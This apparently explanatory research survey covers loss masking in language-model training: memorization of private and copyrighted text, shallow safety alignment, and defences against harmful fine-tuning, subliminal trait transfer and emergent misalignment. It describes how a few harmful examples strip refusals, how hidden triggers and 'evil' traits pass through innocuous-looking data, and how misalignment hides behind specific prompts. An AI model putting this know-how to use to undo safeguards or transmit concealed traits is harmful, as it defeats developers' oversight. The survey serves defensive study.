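Leakage was lower when a model trained on answers it had written itself. After training on its own deliberately false trivia answers, GPT-4.1 showed no misalignment under prompts similar or opposite to the training prompt, and a rate of 11.6% under the exact training prompt. After training on another model's answers, the rate under the exact prompt was 21.6%. The difference matters in practice because Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning for its production models, where a model normally learns from its own attempts.

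Diluting bad data with good data has a similar weakness. When insecure code made up 20% of the training examples, GPT-4o seemed well behaved on ordinary questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the system prompt asked for a code-like format. A developer who avoids markers and inoculation prompts can still end up with hidden triggers, and will know less about what they are.

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, trace much of the leakage to a lack of contrast in the training data. If every example carries the same inoculation prompt, the model gets no examples of how to behave under a slightly different one. They added safe examples with a variety of other prompts, including ones that reject the unwanted trait. Safe examples equal to 5% of the dataset, repeated until they filled 25% of it, reduced leakage to about the level of a model trained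 on safe data alone. They also tied the trait to a reserved token that a provider could block, and paired some safe examples with wrong tokens. The correct token then elicited the trait far more often than any other they tried.

Token Inoculation already has some of this contrast, because it trains on the same questions with and without the marker. In Inoculation Midtraining, every risky-advice conversation carried the marker, which may be one reason its boundary was weak.

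Contrast also makes one kind of labeling error more harmful than the other. Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that putting bad examples among the safe ones brought the trait back, while giving safe examples the inoculation prompt did little harm. They recommend using that prompt for every doubtful example. This advice doesn't fully apply to Token Inoculation. Marking 86% of the biology sentences instead of 40.5% lowered accuracy on ordinary virology, and marking only 25% left more hazardous answers available.

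A marker makes the most sense for knowledge that has legitimate uses. The provider of a closed model gets better answers on related subjects and can restore access for people who need it. The assumption behind Token Inoculation fails for a model with public weights, so removing the knowledge during pretraining suits such a model better. Lee and colleagues say that an open release would need additional defenses that act on the weights.

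Developers have less reason to keep a tendency to give reckless advice, because nobody needs to restore it. A marker is useful there mainly when the bad examples also teach a skill that the developer can't get from cleaner data. Wichers and colleagues found some evidence that this can happen, because two of their inoculation prompts left a small model better at writing correct code even though every training example showed cheating. O'Brien and colleagues tested only instruction following, in reinforcement learning, and writing styles that their model probably already knew, so it is less clear whether a marker would let a model learn a new skill from bad examples.

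## Masking private and copyrighted text against memorization

Language models sometimes repeat parts of their training data word for word, including personal details and copyrighted writing. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) tested the Pythia models on 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. Given the text that came before each item, the 6.9-billion-parameter model completed 13.6% of them exactly, and the 160-million-parameter model 2.7%. The researchers recommend filtering and anonymizing training data aggressively.

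A loss mask is a milder remedy than deletion because it keeps the text in the training data. Copyrighted and private text need different masks. A developer usually wants a model to learn the facts in a news article without repeating its wording, so masking scattered tokens throughout the article may be enough. A phone number has to stay secret, so the mask should cover all of it.

### A mask with the same gaps in every copy

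The goldfish loss, which Hans and colleagues introduced, masks about one in every k tokens throughout the training text. For each token, the software hashes the h tokens before it to a number between 0 and 1, and masks the token if that number is below 1/k. The number looks random, but the same h tokens always produce the same number.

Suppose k = 4 and h = 2, each word is one token, and the training text contains "The old ferry left the harbor at dawn with nine passengers". The hash values below are invented. The table starts at the third word because the first two have too little text before them.

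| Token | ferry | left | the | harbor | at | dawn | with | nine | passengers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two words before it | The old | old ferry | ferry left | left the | the harbor | harbor at | at dawn | dawn with | with nine |
| Hash | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Loss mask | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A model that has been trained on this sentence many times can reproduce "The old ferry left the" but then has to guess the next word. If it guesses "dock", its text no longer matches the original. It may still continue correctly with "at dawn with" and then guess the number, which would give a close but inexact copy such as "The old ferry left the dock at dawn with twelve passengers".

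The software has to mask the same words in every copy of a passage. If it chose them at random for each of 50 copies, the model would train on "harbor" in about 37 of them and learn the whole sentence. Masking every fourth position in the training sequence doesn't solve this, because a copied passage can start at a different position in each document. The hash depends only on nearby words, so it masks "harbor" wherever the sentence appears.

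A small h can instead keep the model from learning ordinary phrases. With h = 2, the mask would cover "harbor" after "left the" in every document, so the model would never train on predicting it there. Hans and colleagues give the example of a model that never learns to end "the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power" correctly. They set h to 13 because a sequence of 13 tokens rarely recurs except in copied text.

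A large h makes the mask sensitive to edits. With h = 13, changing one word changes the hash for each of the next 13 tokens, so a lightly edited copy has different tokens masked. Training on both versions may then cover every word of the shared text. Hans and colleagues recommend standardizing details such as unusual spaces and dashes before hashing, but this doesn't help when someone has rewritten part of a sentence.

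### Results from 2024

Small chances of a wrong guess add up over a long passage. Hans and colleagues illustrate this by supposing that a model gives each memorized token a probability of 0.999 and each masked token 0.95. With k = 4, the chance of reciting 256 tokens without an error is

0.999¹⁹² · 0.95⁶⁴ = 0.03

compared with 0.77 if no tokens are masked. For a passage of only 16 tokens, the chance is still 0.80 with the mask, compared with 0.98 without it. The goldfish loss therefore protects a chapter much better than a sentence.

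In their harshest test, Hans and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B for 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles. The model memorized 84 of the articles verbatim with the ordinary loss and none with the goldfish loss at k = 4.

A more realistic test used a 1.1-billion-parameter model and 20 billion tokens of pretraining text, in which 2,000 Wikipedia passages each appeared 50 times. The researchers measured copying with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share, even if other words come between them. At k = 3 and k = 4, the scores mostly overlapped with those of a model that was never trained on the passages. At k = 4, the first token that differed from the original was a masked one in 81.4% of cases, which supports the explanation that masked tokens interrupt verbatim copying.

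Some copying remained. In the 100-pass test, the word sequences that the goldfish model shared with the originals were about twice as long as those shared by a model that had never read the articles. Close copies like the altered ferry sentence may still be a problem for a copyright owner, but an exact-match test doesn't count them.

The goldfish models did about as well on standard benchmarks as models trained with the ordinary loss. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, adding Wikipedia to the training data helped both kinds of model equally, so the mask did not stop the model from learning facts. The main drawback was slower training. At k = 4, a model has to process 26.7 billion tokens for 20 billion to count toward the loss.

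### Larger models and Apertus

*Democratizing AI* (2025) describes a test of the goldfish loss on models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, with k = 2 and h = 13. The rate of exact recital fell to about the rate for documents left out of the experiment's training. For the 405-billion-parameter model, the rate rose slightly during training, probably because the model had already memorized some of the masked words during its original pretraining on Wikipedia.

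Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using the mask during pretraining. In *Apertus*, they describe training a family of open Swiss models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens with a variant of the goldfish loss. They report that it strongly suppressed verbatim recall, even of text that appeared 128 times in training, and preserved performance on other tasks. They call this the first evaluation of the method at such a scale.

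Without such a mask, a model can memorize a long stretch of a book after 128 repetitions. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) pretrained models on 83 billion tokens that included excerpts from public-domain books. Each excerpt had 8,192 tokens, and 500 of them appeared 128 times each. Given the first 50 tokens of an excerpt, the 8-billion-parameter model reproduced the next 8,000 without an error for 248 of those 500 excerpts.

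Besides masking tokens, the Apertus developers filtered out personal information and removed pages whose owners had opted out of AI training. Filtering is especially important for personal information because the goldfish loss is poorly suited to protecting short secrets. Suppose a phone number has ten digits and each is one token. At k = 4, the mask covers two or three digits on average, so if the model memorizes the rest, only 100 or 1,000 possible numbers remain. If the phone number appears after different text on several web pages, the mask covers different digits each time, so the model may learn all ten.

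### Memory that a recital test can miss

A model that fails to recite a passage may still have learned much of it. Xu and colleagues found that recall was strongest when the prompt came from the beginning of a training sequence and fell sharply when the prompt started even slightly later. Most earlier tests, including those of Hans and colleagues, used prompts from the beginning. Because recall depends on the starting point, a test that uses later prompts can show little copying whether or not the developer used a mask.

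Xu and colleagues then replaced the first 4,000 tokens of each repeated excerpt with unrelated text that kept changing, and trained new models with the ordinary loss. They tested these models on the rest of each excerpt.

| 8-billion-parameter model | ROUGE-L after 1 reading | ROUGE-L after 128 readings | Perplexity after 1 reading | Perplexity after 128 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original excerpts | 0.185 | 0.965 | 16.1 | 1.01 |
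| Beginning replaced | 0.176 | 0.181 | 82.2 | 3.6 |

Unrelated texts have a ROUGE-L score of about 0.18, so the model with replaced beginnings showed no sign of copying. Yet its perplexity on the repeated text fell from 82.2 to 3.6, so it had become far better at predicting each word when given the correct preceding words. The experiment didn't use the goldfish loss, but a model trained with that loss could retain the same kind of memory, because it still trains on most of the words in every passage.

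Hans and colleagues found direct evidence of such traces using membership inference, which tries to tell whether a text was in the training data. They set the test to wrongly flag only 0.1% of texts that the model had not been trained on. A test based on the model's loss identified over 95% of the training passages after ordinary training, but under 10% with k = 3 or 4. A more sensitive test, which also considered how compressible each text was, still identified well over 60%. A developer who must hide that someone's record was in the training data can't rely on the goldfish loss.

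### Masking a whole signature

To protect a particular secret, a developer can mask all of it. Kosireddy and Lucas tested this in *Empirical Evaluation of Loss Masking to Selectively Prevent Memorization* (2025) by fine-tuning a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 model on emails from the energy company Enron. They added an invented signature, with a name, address, phone number and email address, to 100 of the emails. They trained one version of the model with the full loss and another with the signature masked.

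When each model was prompted 100 times with "Best Regards" and the invented name, the ordinary model completed the signature every time and the masked model never did. When the prompt was only a space, the ordinary model wrote the whole signature in 47% of its samples and the masked model again in none.

In a second experiment, the researchers inserted the odd phrase "milk represent particular" into 100 emails and ended each email with a notice that the text had been modified. They masked the phrase but not the notice. When the phrase appeared in the prompt, the masked model wrote the notice 89% of the time, compared with 75% for the ordinary model. From an empty prompt, the masked model never wrote the phrase, while the ordinary model wrote it in 6% of its samples. The masked model had therefore learned to respond to a phrase it didn't write, much like the models that learned facts about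 fictitious authors whose names were masked.

These results come from one small model and one secret whose exact location the researchers knew. With 100 samples, a count of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The signature test also counted only complete, verbatim copies, so a model that wrote just the phone number would have passed. Kosireddy and Lucas cite earlier research showing that a filter that blocks every exact copy can still let slightly reworded ones through.

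### The name in the hidden states

A follow-up paper, *Loss Masking Under the Hood* (Kosireddy and Lucas, 2026), examined GPT-2 models with 124, 355 and 774 million parameters. The mask again stopped the models from writing the protected words. But linear probes and other tests showed that the models' hidden states fully encoded the identity of those words, with or without the mask.

How serious this is depends on where the information comes from. When a model reads a name, its hidden states have to represent it in some way, even if the name never appeared in its training data. A mask that leaves tokens in the input can't prevent this. Recovering a name from the hidden states when it is absent from the input would be stronger evidence of memorization.

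*Mechanistic Auditing of Privacy Retention in LLM Summarization* (Begum, 2026) reports a similar separation without any loss masking. Two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters read news articles and wrote summaries with a placeholder instead of each person's name. The real name was still easy to recover from the hidden states where the model wrote the placeholder. Removing that information didn't make the model worse at writing the placeholder, so the model didn't need the name for that task. Checking the written summaries would not reveal this leak, which matters when a company shares a model's hidden states with others, for instance for safety audits.

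### Measuring memory with planted secrets

Researchers often measure memorization with canaries, which are made-up records containing a secret that they plant in the training data. Exposure shows how highly the model then ranks the true secret among a set of candidates:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

With 20,000 candidates, exposure is 14.29 if the true secret ranks first, 7.64 if it ranks 100th and 1 if it ranks 10,000th. If a model has not memorized the secret at all, its median exposure is about 1. Exposure can detect weak memorization before the model can reproduce the secret.

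Schwarzschild and colleagues used this measure in their October 2026 study of secret codes in fine-tuning data. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes images and text, to find buttons and other items in screenshots. In each canary, the task was to type a code such as PRJ-TQW7-2KMP. The code was always a target in the response, but in the screenshot it was either visible or blacked out. They hid the code in both cases for the test.

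| Code in the training input | Times each canary appeared | Median exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 128 | 1.39 |
| Blacked out | 4 | 14.29 |

An exposure of 1.39 corresponds to a rank of about 7,600 out of 20,000, which is hardly better than guessing. When the researchers gave the model a different code, it output the new one 91.2% of the time, so it had learned to copy the code it was given. When they hid the codes during training, the model ranked the true code first after only four appearances.

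Text showed a similar difference. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B learned to classify questions from bank customers, and some training examples included a four-digit reference number. Median exposure was still below 1.2 after 64 appearances when the number was visible in the input, but exposure reached its maximum of 13.29 by 16 appearances when the number was hidden.

The size of the gradient explains much of this, since a token that the model already predicts well gets only a small push. Suppose each character of the code is one token. If the model can read the code and copy each character with a probability of 0.99, the push is only 0.01. If the code is hidden and the model must choose among 32 possible characters, the right one starts with a probability near 0.03 and the push is 0.97. The model can then lower the loss only by connecting the code with whatever else is in the input, such as the rest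 of the screenshot.

Codes that the input contained in disguised form usually fell in between. When the screenshot showed the code with its characters reversed and shifted four places in the alphabet, median exposure after four appearances was 8.76, even though the instructions explained how to decode it. The model memorized more when the code was harder to work out from the input.

### Why half-done redaction is worse than none

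Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on customer service chats. In one chat, a customer writes an account number, and the assistant repeats it to confirm. The company can treat the two copies of the number in several ways.

| Number in the customer's message | Number in the assistant's reply | How the model can lower its loss on the number |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | counts toward the loss | copy it from the message |
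| Redacted | counts toward the loss | memorize it |
| Visible | masked | no loss on the number |
| Redacted | redacted | no loss on the number |

If a company redacts only the customer's message, the model can no longer copy details from it when predicting a reply that repeats them, so training pushes the model to memorize them instead. The company might choose this because customers' messages seem to be the sensitive part of the data, but prompt masking already excludes those messages from the loss.

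The same thing can happen by accident. Suppose a detector finds 90% of account numbers, and its errors in the customer's message and the reply are independent. It misses the number in 10% of the replies, and in 90% of those chats it has removed the number from the message, which is the combination that makes memorization most likely. Real errors are probably less independent, because a detector that fails to recognize a number once may fail again. A developer can avoid much of the problem by searching the whole conversation for every number the detector finds, then removing or masking all the copies.

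Leaving a secret visible isn't a safe policy either. Schwarzschild and colleagues warn against treating low exposure as a general guarantee of privacy and recommend other protections, such as scrubbing the data. Their result also depends on the model already being able to copy from its input. They suggest that an untrained model, which can't yet do this, might memorize even a visible code.

Many secrets appear only in the prompt. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) examines the risk that a model memorizes them in tasks such as planning a patient's follow-up care, where the health record contains personal details that the answer doesn't need. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) demonstrated the risk of such secrets being recovered from a fine-tuned model, mainly for models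 trained with loss on both prompts and responses. Masking prompts should make the secrets harder to recover, but it can't guarantee that they stay private.

### How far to trust a memorization test

A model can output a correct secret without having memorized it if the prompt contains enough hints. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, repeated earlier tests in 32 languages while controlling for overlap between the prompt and the personal information. They conclude that hints in the prompt explain most of the leakage those tests found. Such hints could also explain some of the items that the Pythia models completed, since an email address often contains a name and a company that appear just before it. They are less likely to explain phone numbers.

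Canary tests avoid this problem when the code is random and hidden, but their results depend heavily on the training setup. Schwarzschild and colleagues inserted the same canaries eight times each in the first, middle or last fifth of GPT-OSS-20B's fine-tuning.

| Learning rate | First fifth | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.68 | 8.74 | 13.29 |
| Falling toward the end | 8.76 | 8.16 | 1.32 |

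With a constant learning rate, the canaries that appeared latest in training had the highest exposure, perhaps because the model had less time to forget them. When the learning rate fell during training, the last canaries changed the parameters very little.

How well the model memorized a canary also depended on the other canaries in the training data. In the screenshot experiment, codes that appeared twice had a median exposure of 9.97 when the other canaries were also rare. Their median exposure reached the maximum of 14.29 when the researchers added canaries that appeared 8 or 16 times. Training on the frequent codes may have taught the model to associate screenshots with codes, which would make the rare ones easier to learn.

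Even the maximum exposure score doesn't show that the model would write the code when asked. A score of 14.29 means that the true code ranked above 19,999 others, but the format allows 2⁴³ codes, or nearly nine trillion. If one prompt fails to extract a code, another might still succeed. And if canaries become detectable after eight appearances, a developer can't conclude that a real customer's record is safe when it appears only seven times.

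## Masking tokens that erode safety training or carry hidden traits

Some training text looks harmless but changes a model in ways its developer doesn't want. Fine-tuning a chat model on ordinary requests and answers can make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests, and fine-tuning it on lists of numbers can pass on a preference from the model that generated them. Researchers have traced much of both effects to particular tokens and tested the effect of excluding those tokens from the loss.

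### Refusals depend on their first words

Chat models tend to refuse in set phrases. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they made the base model, which has had no safety training, begin each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", its share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The base model had already learned from ordinary text how such a sentence continues, so safety training can succeed on most tests by changing only how replies begin.

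Safety training seems to change mainly the first few tokens of a response. When Qi and colleagues compared the base and chat models' predictions along harmful answers, the two differed far more at the first few tokens than at later ones. The chat model was unlikely to begin a harmful answer, but once one had begun, it was almost as likely as the base model to continue it. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model produced harmful content 42.1% of the time.

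This also makes refusals easy to remove. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the chat model's rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps. The model had given the opening words of those answers very low probabilities, so those words had the highest losses and the largest gradients.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. The KL divergence between the base and chat models, a measure of how much their predictions differ, fell from about 1.8 at the start of a reply to about 0.5 later on. One explanation, from *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), is that once a refusal has begun, the base model already predicts the rest well, so the later words supply little gradient.

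Training can reduce this concentration. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged form of preference training that suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as ordinary DPO. Models also keep some ability to recognize harm late in a reply. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), this recognition is clearly detectable in their hidden states when software inserts the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn.

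Qi and colleagues used what amounts to a loss mask to make refusals more robust. They wrote examples in which a harmful answer breaks off after up to 100 tokens and a refusal follows, and computed the loss only on the refusal, so the model saw the harmful opening but wasn't trained to produce it. Developers do the same for agents when they mask a mistake and train on the recovery. This training cut the rate of harmful replies from 42.1% to 2.8% when the model was given five tokens of a harmful answer to start from. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo the model's safety training.

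### How TOSS scores tokens

TOSS, the method in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (March 2026), is meant for companies that let customers fine-tune a chat model on their own data. Like excess loss, its score compares the losses of two models, but one of the two is deliberately unsafe. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the chat model on harmful requests with harmful answers, and another on a small sample of ordinary, useful examples. They then scored every response token in the customer's data:

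score = loss under the useful model − loss under the harmful model

A high score means the harmful model predicts the token much better than the useful one. The software ranks all tokens in the dataset together and masks the top 10%. The losses below are invented.

| Token | Loss, useful model | Loss, harmful model | Score | Loss mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure", opening a reply about how to get into a boss's safe | 3.0 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 0 |
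| "the", later in that reply | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1 |
| "42", in a math answer | 0.4 | 2.9 | −2.5 | 1 |

As an alternative, the researchers tried masking the first five tokens of every answer. This made the model safer than ordinary fine-tuning did, but less useful, because the model also learns the task from the openings of good answers. It also left unmasked the later tokens that moved the model toward the harmful model, some of which named something criminal while others were everyday words.

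The main experiment fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 90,000 ordinary examples mixed with 22,000 harmful ones. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of a model fine-tuned on all the data, so a score of 50 means no difference. HEx-PHI is the set of harmful requests that Qi and colleagues used, Anthropic HH is another safety test, and SlimOrca measures usefulness. SEAL is an earlier method that drops whole examples.

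| Method | HEx-PHI | Anthropic HH | SlimOrca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens masked | 65.0 | 52.5 | 48.0 |
| SEAL | 68.8 | 58.2 | 57.4 |
| TOSS | 87.5 | 88.8 | 68.4 |
| TOSS-Pro | 93.8 | 88.9 | 68.9 |

TOSS-Pro improves the harmful model in rounds by adding the examples with the highest-scoring tokens to that model's training data. The gains were smaller on Llama-2-7B-Chat, where the HEx-PHI win rates were 69.9 for TOSS and 74.4 for TOSS-Pro.

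The comparison is a bit unfair to SEAL. Each method discarded 10% of the data, but about 20% of the examples were harmful, so even a perfect whole-example filter would have kept nearly half of the harmful ones. TOSS still did better when the researchers varied the share they discarded.

Win rates also don't measure how unsafe the final models were. In one test, the customer's data included harmful examples about privacy, a subject missing from the harmful model's training. TOSS won 90.8% of the HEx-PHI comparisons, but its model complied with 53.0% of the harmful requests, compared with 87.6% after ordinary fine-tuning.

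The results are weakest for data that looks harmless. The researchers combined the 90,000 ordinary examples with 400 that teach the model to describe itself as obedient and some others known to weaken refusals. None were openly harmful. On this dataset, TOSS scored 55.8 on HEx-PHI, almost the same as SEAL's 55.6, but it did better than SEAL on Anthropic HH (57.6 to 51.8) and on usefulness (60.6 to 52.4). Masking helped a great deal when a fifth of the examples were openly harmful, but only a little here, where a developer would most need help finding the tokens.

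### Holding the opening in place

Qi and colleagues protected the first five tokens without masking them. Their loss gives each token a weight that depends on how far its probability has already moved:

w = 2 / (1 + r^β), where r = the token's probability now / its probability in the original chat model

When training starts, r is 1, so every token has a weight of 1. β is 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that. Suppose the original model gives a word in a harmful opening a probability of 0.001, and training raises it to 0.01. At the second position, the word's weight drops to 0.02, so it contributes almost nothing to further training. At the fiftieth position, the same tenfold rise would leave a weight of 0.89. If a word in an ordinary opening goes from 0.3 to 0.6, its probability has only doubled, and its weight at the second position is still 0.4.

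The rule therefore acts like a mask that applies only when training would make an unlikely opening common. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful replies 4.6% of the time with this loss and 88.9% with the ordinary loss. Fine-tuning on harmless dialogue summaries raised the rate from 1.5% to 23.4% with the ordinary loss but only to 3.2% with the new one, which produced summaries nearly as good. Accuracy on grade-school math was lower with the new loss, at 37.4% compared with 41.7%. Nobody seems to have compared this loss with TOSS on the same data.

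*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) protects particular tokens instead of positions. The researchers compared a chat model with its base model on harmful requests and picked the 50 tokens whose probability safety training had raised most. The top ten include "I", "cannot", "but", "or" and a comma. Adding a fixed amount to the scores of these 50 tokens in Qwen2.5-7B cut the success rate of harmful prompts from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same to random tokens gave a rate of 35.0%. Forbidding the 50 tokens raised the rate only to 41.5%, so the model had other ways to refuse.

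The method keeps the probabilities of these words close to the original model's during fine-tuning. Masking the loss on the same words would help little, because a harmful answer makes "cannot" less likely by training the model to write something else in its place. The mask would need to cover those replacement words.

### Traits that pass through numbers

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through training data with no visible connection to the trait. Cloud and colleagues reported it in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers tell a "teacher" model in its system prompt that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers. They then fine-tune a "student", normally a copy of the same original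 model, on about 10,000 of these lists without the system prompt. When asked for its favorite animal, the student may now answer "cat".

Worse traits can also pass from teacher to student through numbers. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a teacher with an "evil" system prompt. Its students gave unsafe answers 10.7% of the time after training on 10,000 number-only examples and 33.7% after 40,000, compared with 2.0% for a student trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher.

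Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, measure how much of the trait a piece of text carries by scoring it under different system prompts:

gap = log P(text | biased prompt) − average log P(text | neutral prompts)

The log probability of a text is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so each token contributes separately to the gap. A digit adds nothing if the cat-loving teacher and a neutral one both give it a probability of 0.3, but adds ln 3, or about 1.1, if the cat-loving teacher gives it 0.6 and the neutral one 0.2. For text the cat-loving teacher generates, the gap can't be negative on average, because its prompt makes it more likely to choose tokens that add to the gap.

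The signal is faint for a single example, so someone inspecting the data line by line would find almost nothing. The correlation between an example's gap and how far one training step on it moved the student toward the trait was 0.05 to 0.27. When Liu and colleagues sorted the examples into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each group, the correlation after 200 steps was 0.77 to 0.85.

### Masking the divergence tokens

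Schrodi and colleagues (2025) looked for the tokens responsible for transmitting hidden traits, in models that included Gemma-3-4B. They defined divergence tokens as those where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. If a list begins "378, 232, 489", a teacher biased toward cats and one biased toward owls may both continue with "5" but differ on the next digit. Only that second digit, which looks like any other, is a divergence token.

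*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that masking the rare divergence tokens mostly removed the transfer. Liu and colleagues also report that students trained on the divergence tokens alone still picked up the trait. Together, the two results are stronger evidence than either alone, because masking could also have worked by weakening training in general.

A mask of this kind may be less effective with more data. When Dong and colleagues masked divergence tokens in their own experiments (5.5% to 5.9% of all tokens), the transfer became weaker but still grew with the number of examples. The gap calculation suggests that the unmasked tokens carry small amounts of the trait that add up, because two teachers can agree on the most likely digit and still give it slightly different probabilities.

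Masking only the trait's name does not stop a student model from learning the trait. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026), students learned to match a teacher's probabilities for other words, with the trait word left out of the loss. On neutral prompts, the students still gave the trait word an average probability of 0.51 in a Pythia model and 0.62 in a Qwen model. A model has far more words in its vocabulary than dimensions in its hidden state, so related words have to share directions, and raising the probability of some also raises the others. The same sharing made "Yes" more likely when Razin and colleagues trained a model to prefer "No" to "Never".

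### How fragile the transfer is

Subliminal learning depends heavily on the training setup. Most of these experiments use LoRA, which freezes the model's parameters and trains a small add-on to them. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, also found that transfer was typically absent in full fine-tuning, but that explicit penalties on changing the model could produce it. This is a safety concern because developers use such penalties to prevent unwanted changes. However, *Subliminal Steering* (2026), which uses a stronger way of biasing the teacher, reports transfer without LoRA, so full fine-tuning is not a reliable defense.

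The system prompt also affects how strongly the trait appears. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using Qwen's default system prompt, which begins "You are Qwen". With the same prompt at test time, 50.4% of the model's answers mentioned wolves, compared with 8.9% before training. With an empty system prompt, 12.9% did. In similar models that had picked up a preference for cats or eagles, switching off the add-on only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect.

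Developers normally mask the system prompt, so a model isn't trained to write "Qwen" there. But much of the trait depended on how the model processed that word. Gradient still reaches masked tokens through attention, and here it contributed to a trait the developer would not have wanted.

### Masking the source of emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment starts from data that is openly bad, such as wrong medical advice, but the harm spreads to unrelated subjects. Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, tested whether masking part of the bad answers would stop the spread. They started from a published version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that bad medical advice had already made misaligned, and scored each token in 6,849 bad answers:

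score = log probability after the bad fine-tuning − log probability before it

They then fine-tuned a fresh 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the same answers with the top 40% of tokens masked. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy with a random 40% masked. Each model answered eight non-medical questions 100 times. They repeated the whole procedure with Qwen models.

| Training | Llama, misaligned answers | Qwen, misaligned answers |
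|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Full loss | 8.6% | 4.5% |
| Random 40% masked | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| Top 40% masked | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Few of the high-scoring tokens were medical. In Llama, many were words that made the advice sound too certain, such as "completely", "perfectly", "safe" and "only". Masud and Parvez suggest that the misalignment comes more from the confident wording than from the wrong content. In Qwen, the same words scored highly mostly because they were hard to predict, so this explanation may not generalize, although the mask worked in both models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, which also suggests that the most harmful training examples may not be the most obviously wrong ones.

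Misaligned answers fell from 69 in 800 to 3 with masking, but this may be partly because the masked model learned less of everything in the data. High-scoring tokens tend to have high losses, so masking them removes much more of the training signal than masking random ones does. The masked Llama model predicted new bad answers far less well than the fully trained one, with a perplexity of 12.5 against 6.3. A random mask that removed the same total loss would test this explanation. Masud and Parvez list that test as future work and trained only one model per condition.

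The eight questions could also miss misalignment that appears only in contexts resembling the training data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behavior. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual eight questions, but it gave misaligned answers to two of them when the system prompt was about coding. Masud and Parvez's masked models would need a similar test with medical prompts.

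### Finding the tokens without knowing the trait

"Sure", a digit and the word "completely" share no feature that a filter for harmful text could detect. Researchers found such tokens by comparing two sets of predictions, so the quality of the mask depends on that comparison. When the TOSS researchers trained Llama-2's harmful model on 500 harmful examples instead of 1,300, the HEx-PHI win rate fell from about 69 to 43.8, lower than with no masking. Two rounds of TOSS-Pro raised it to about 74.

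The share of tokens masked also varied. Divergence tokens were under 6% of the data, TOSS masked 10%, and Masud and Parvez masked 40% but did not test a smaller share. In their Llama data, the top 10% of tokens accounted for half of the total positive score, so a smaller mask might have been enough.

Each of these methods requires some knowledge of the problem. TOSS needs examples of the harm. Masud and Parvez's method needs a model that the same kind of data has already made misaligned, so a developer would first have to train such a model and notice what was wrong with it. To find divergence tokens, a developer has to know which teacher wrote the data and how it would have answered with a different trait. Inoculation prompting, which Tan and colleagues found also reduces subliminal transfer, needs a description of the trait.

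Masks may not have to be recomputed for every model. Those that TOSS computed with Llama-3-8B also made related models with 1 and 3 billion parameters safer, with HEx-PHI win rates of 69.9 and 66.9. But these models share a tokenizer and much of their training. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that the examples that cause the most emergent misalignment differ from one model to another, so a mask made for one model family could miss the most harmful tokens for another.

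*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) makes some progress on traits that nobody has named. It presents STIFLE, an unsupervised method that identified and prevented subliminal transfer without lowering performance on the task. To test it, the researchers built data for eight new fine-tuning tasks, and a preference for an animal passed to the student in all eight.
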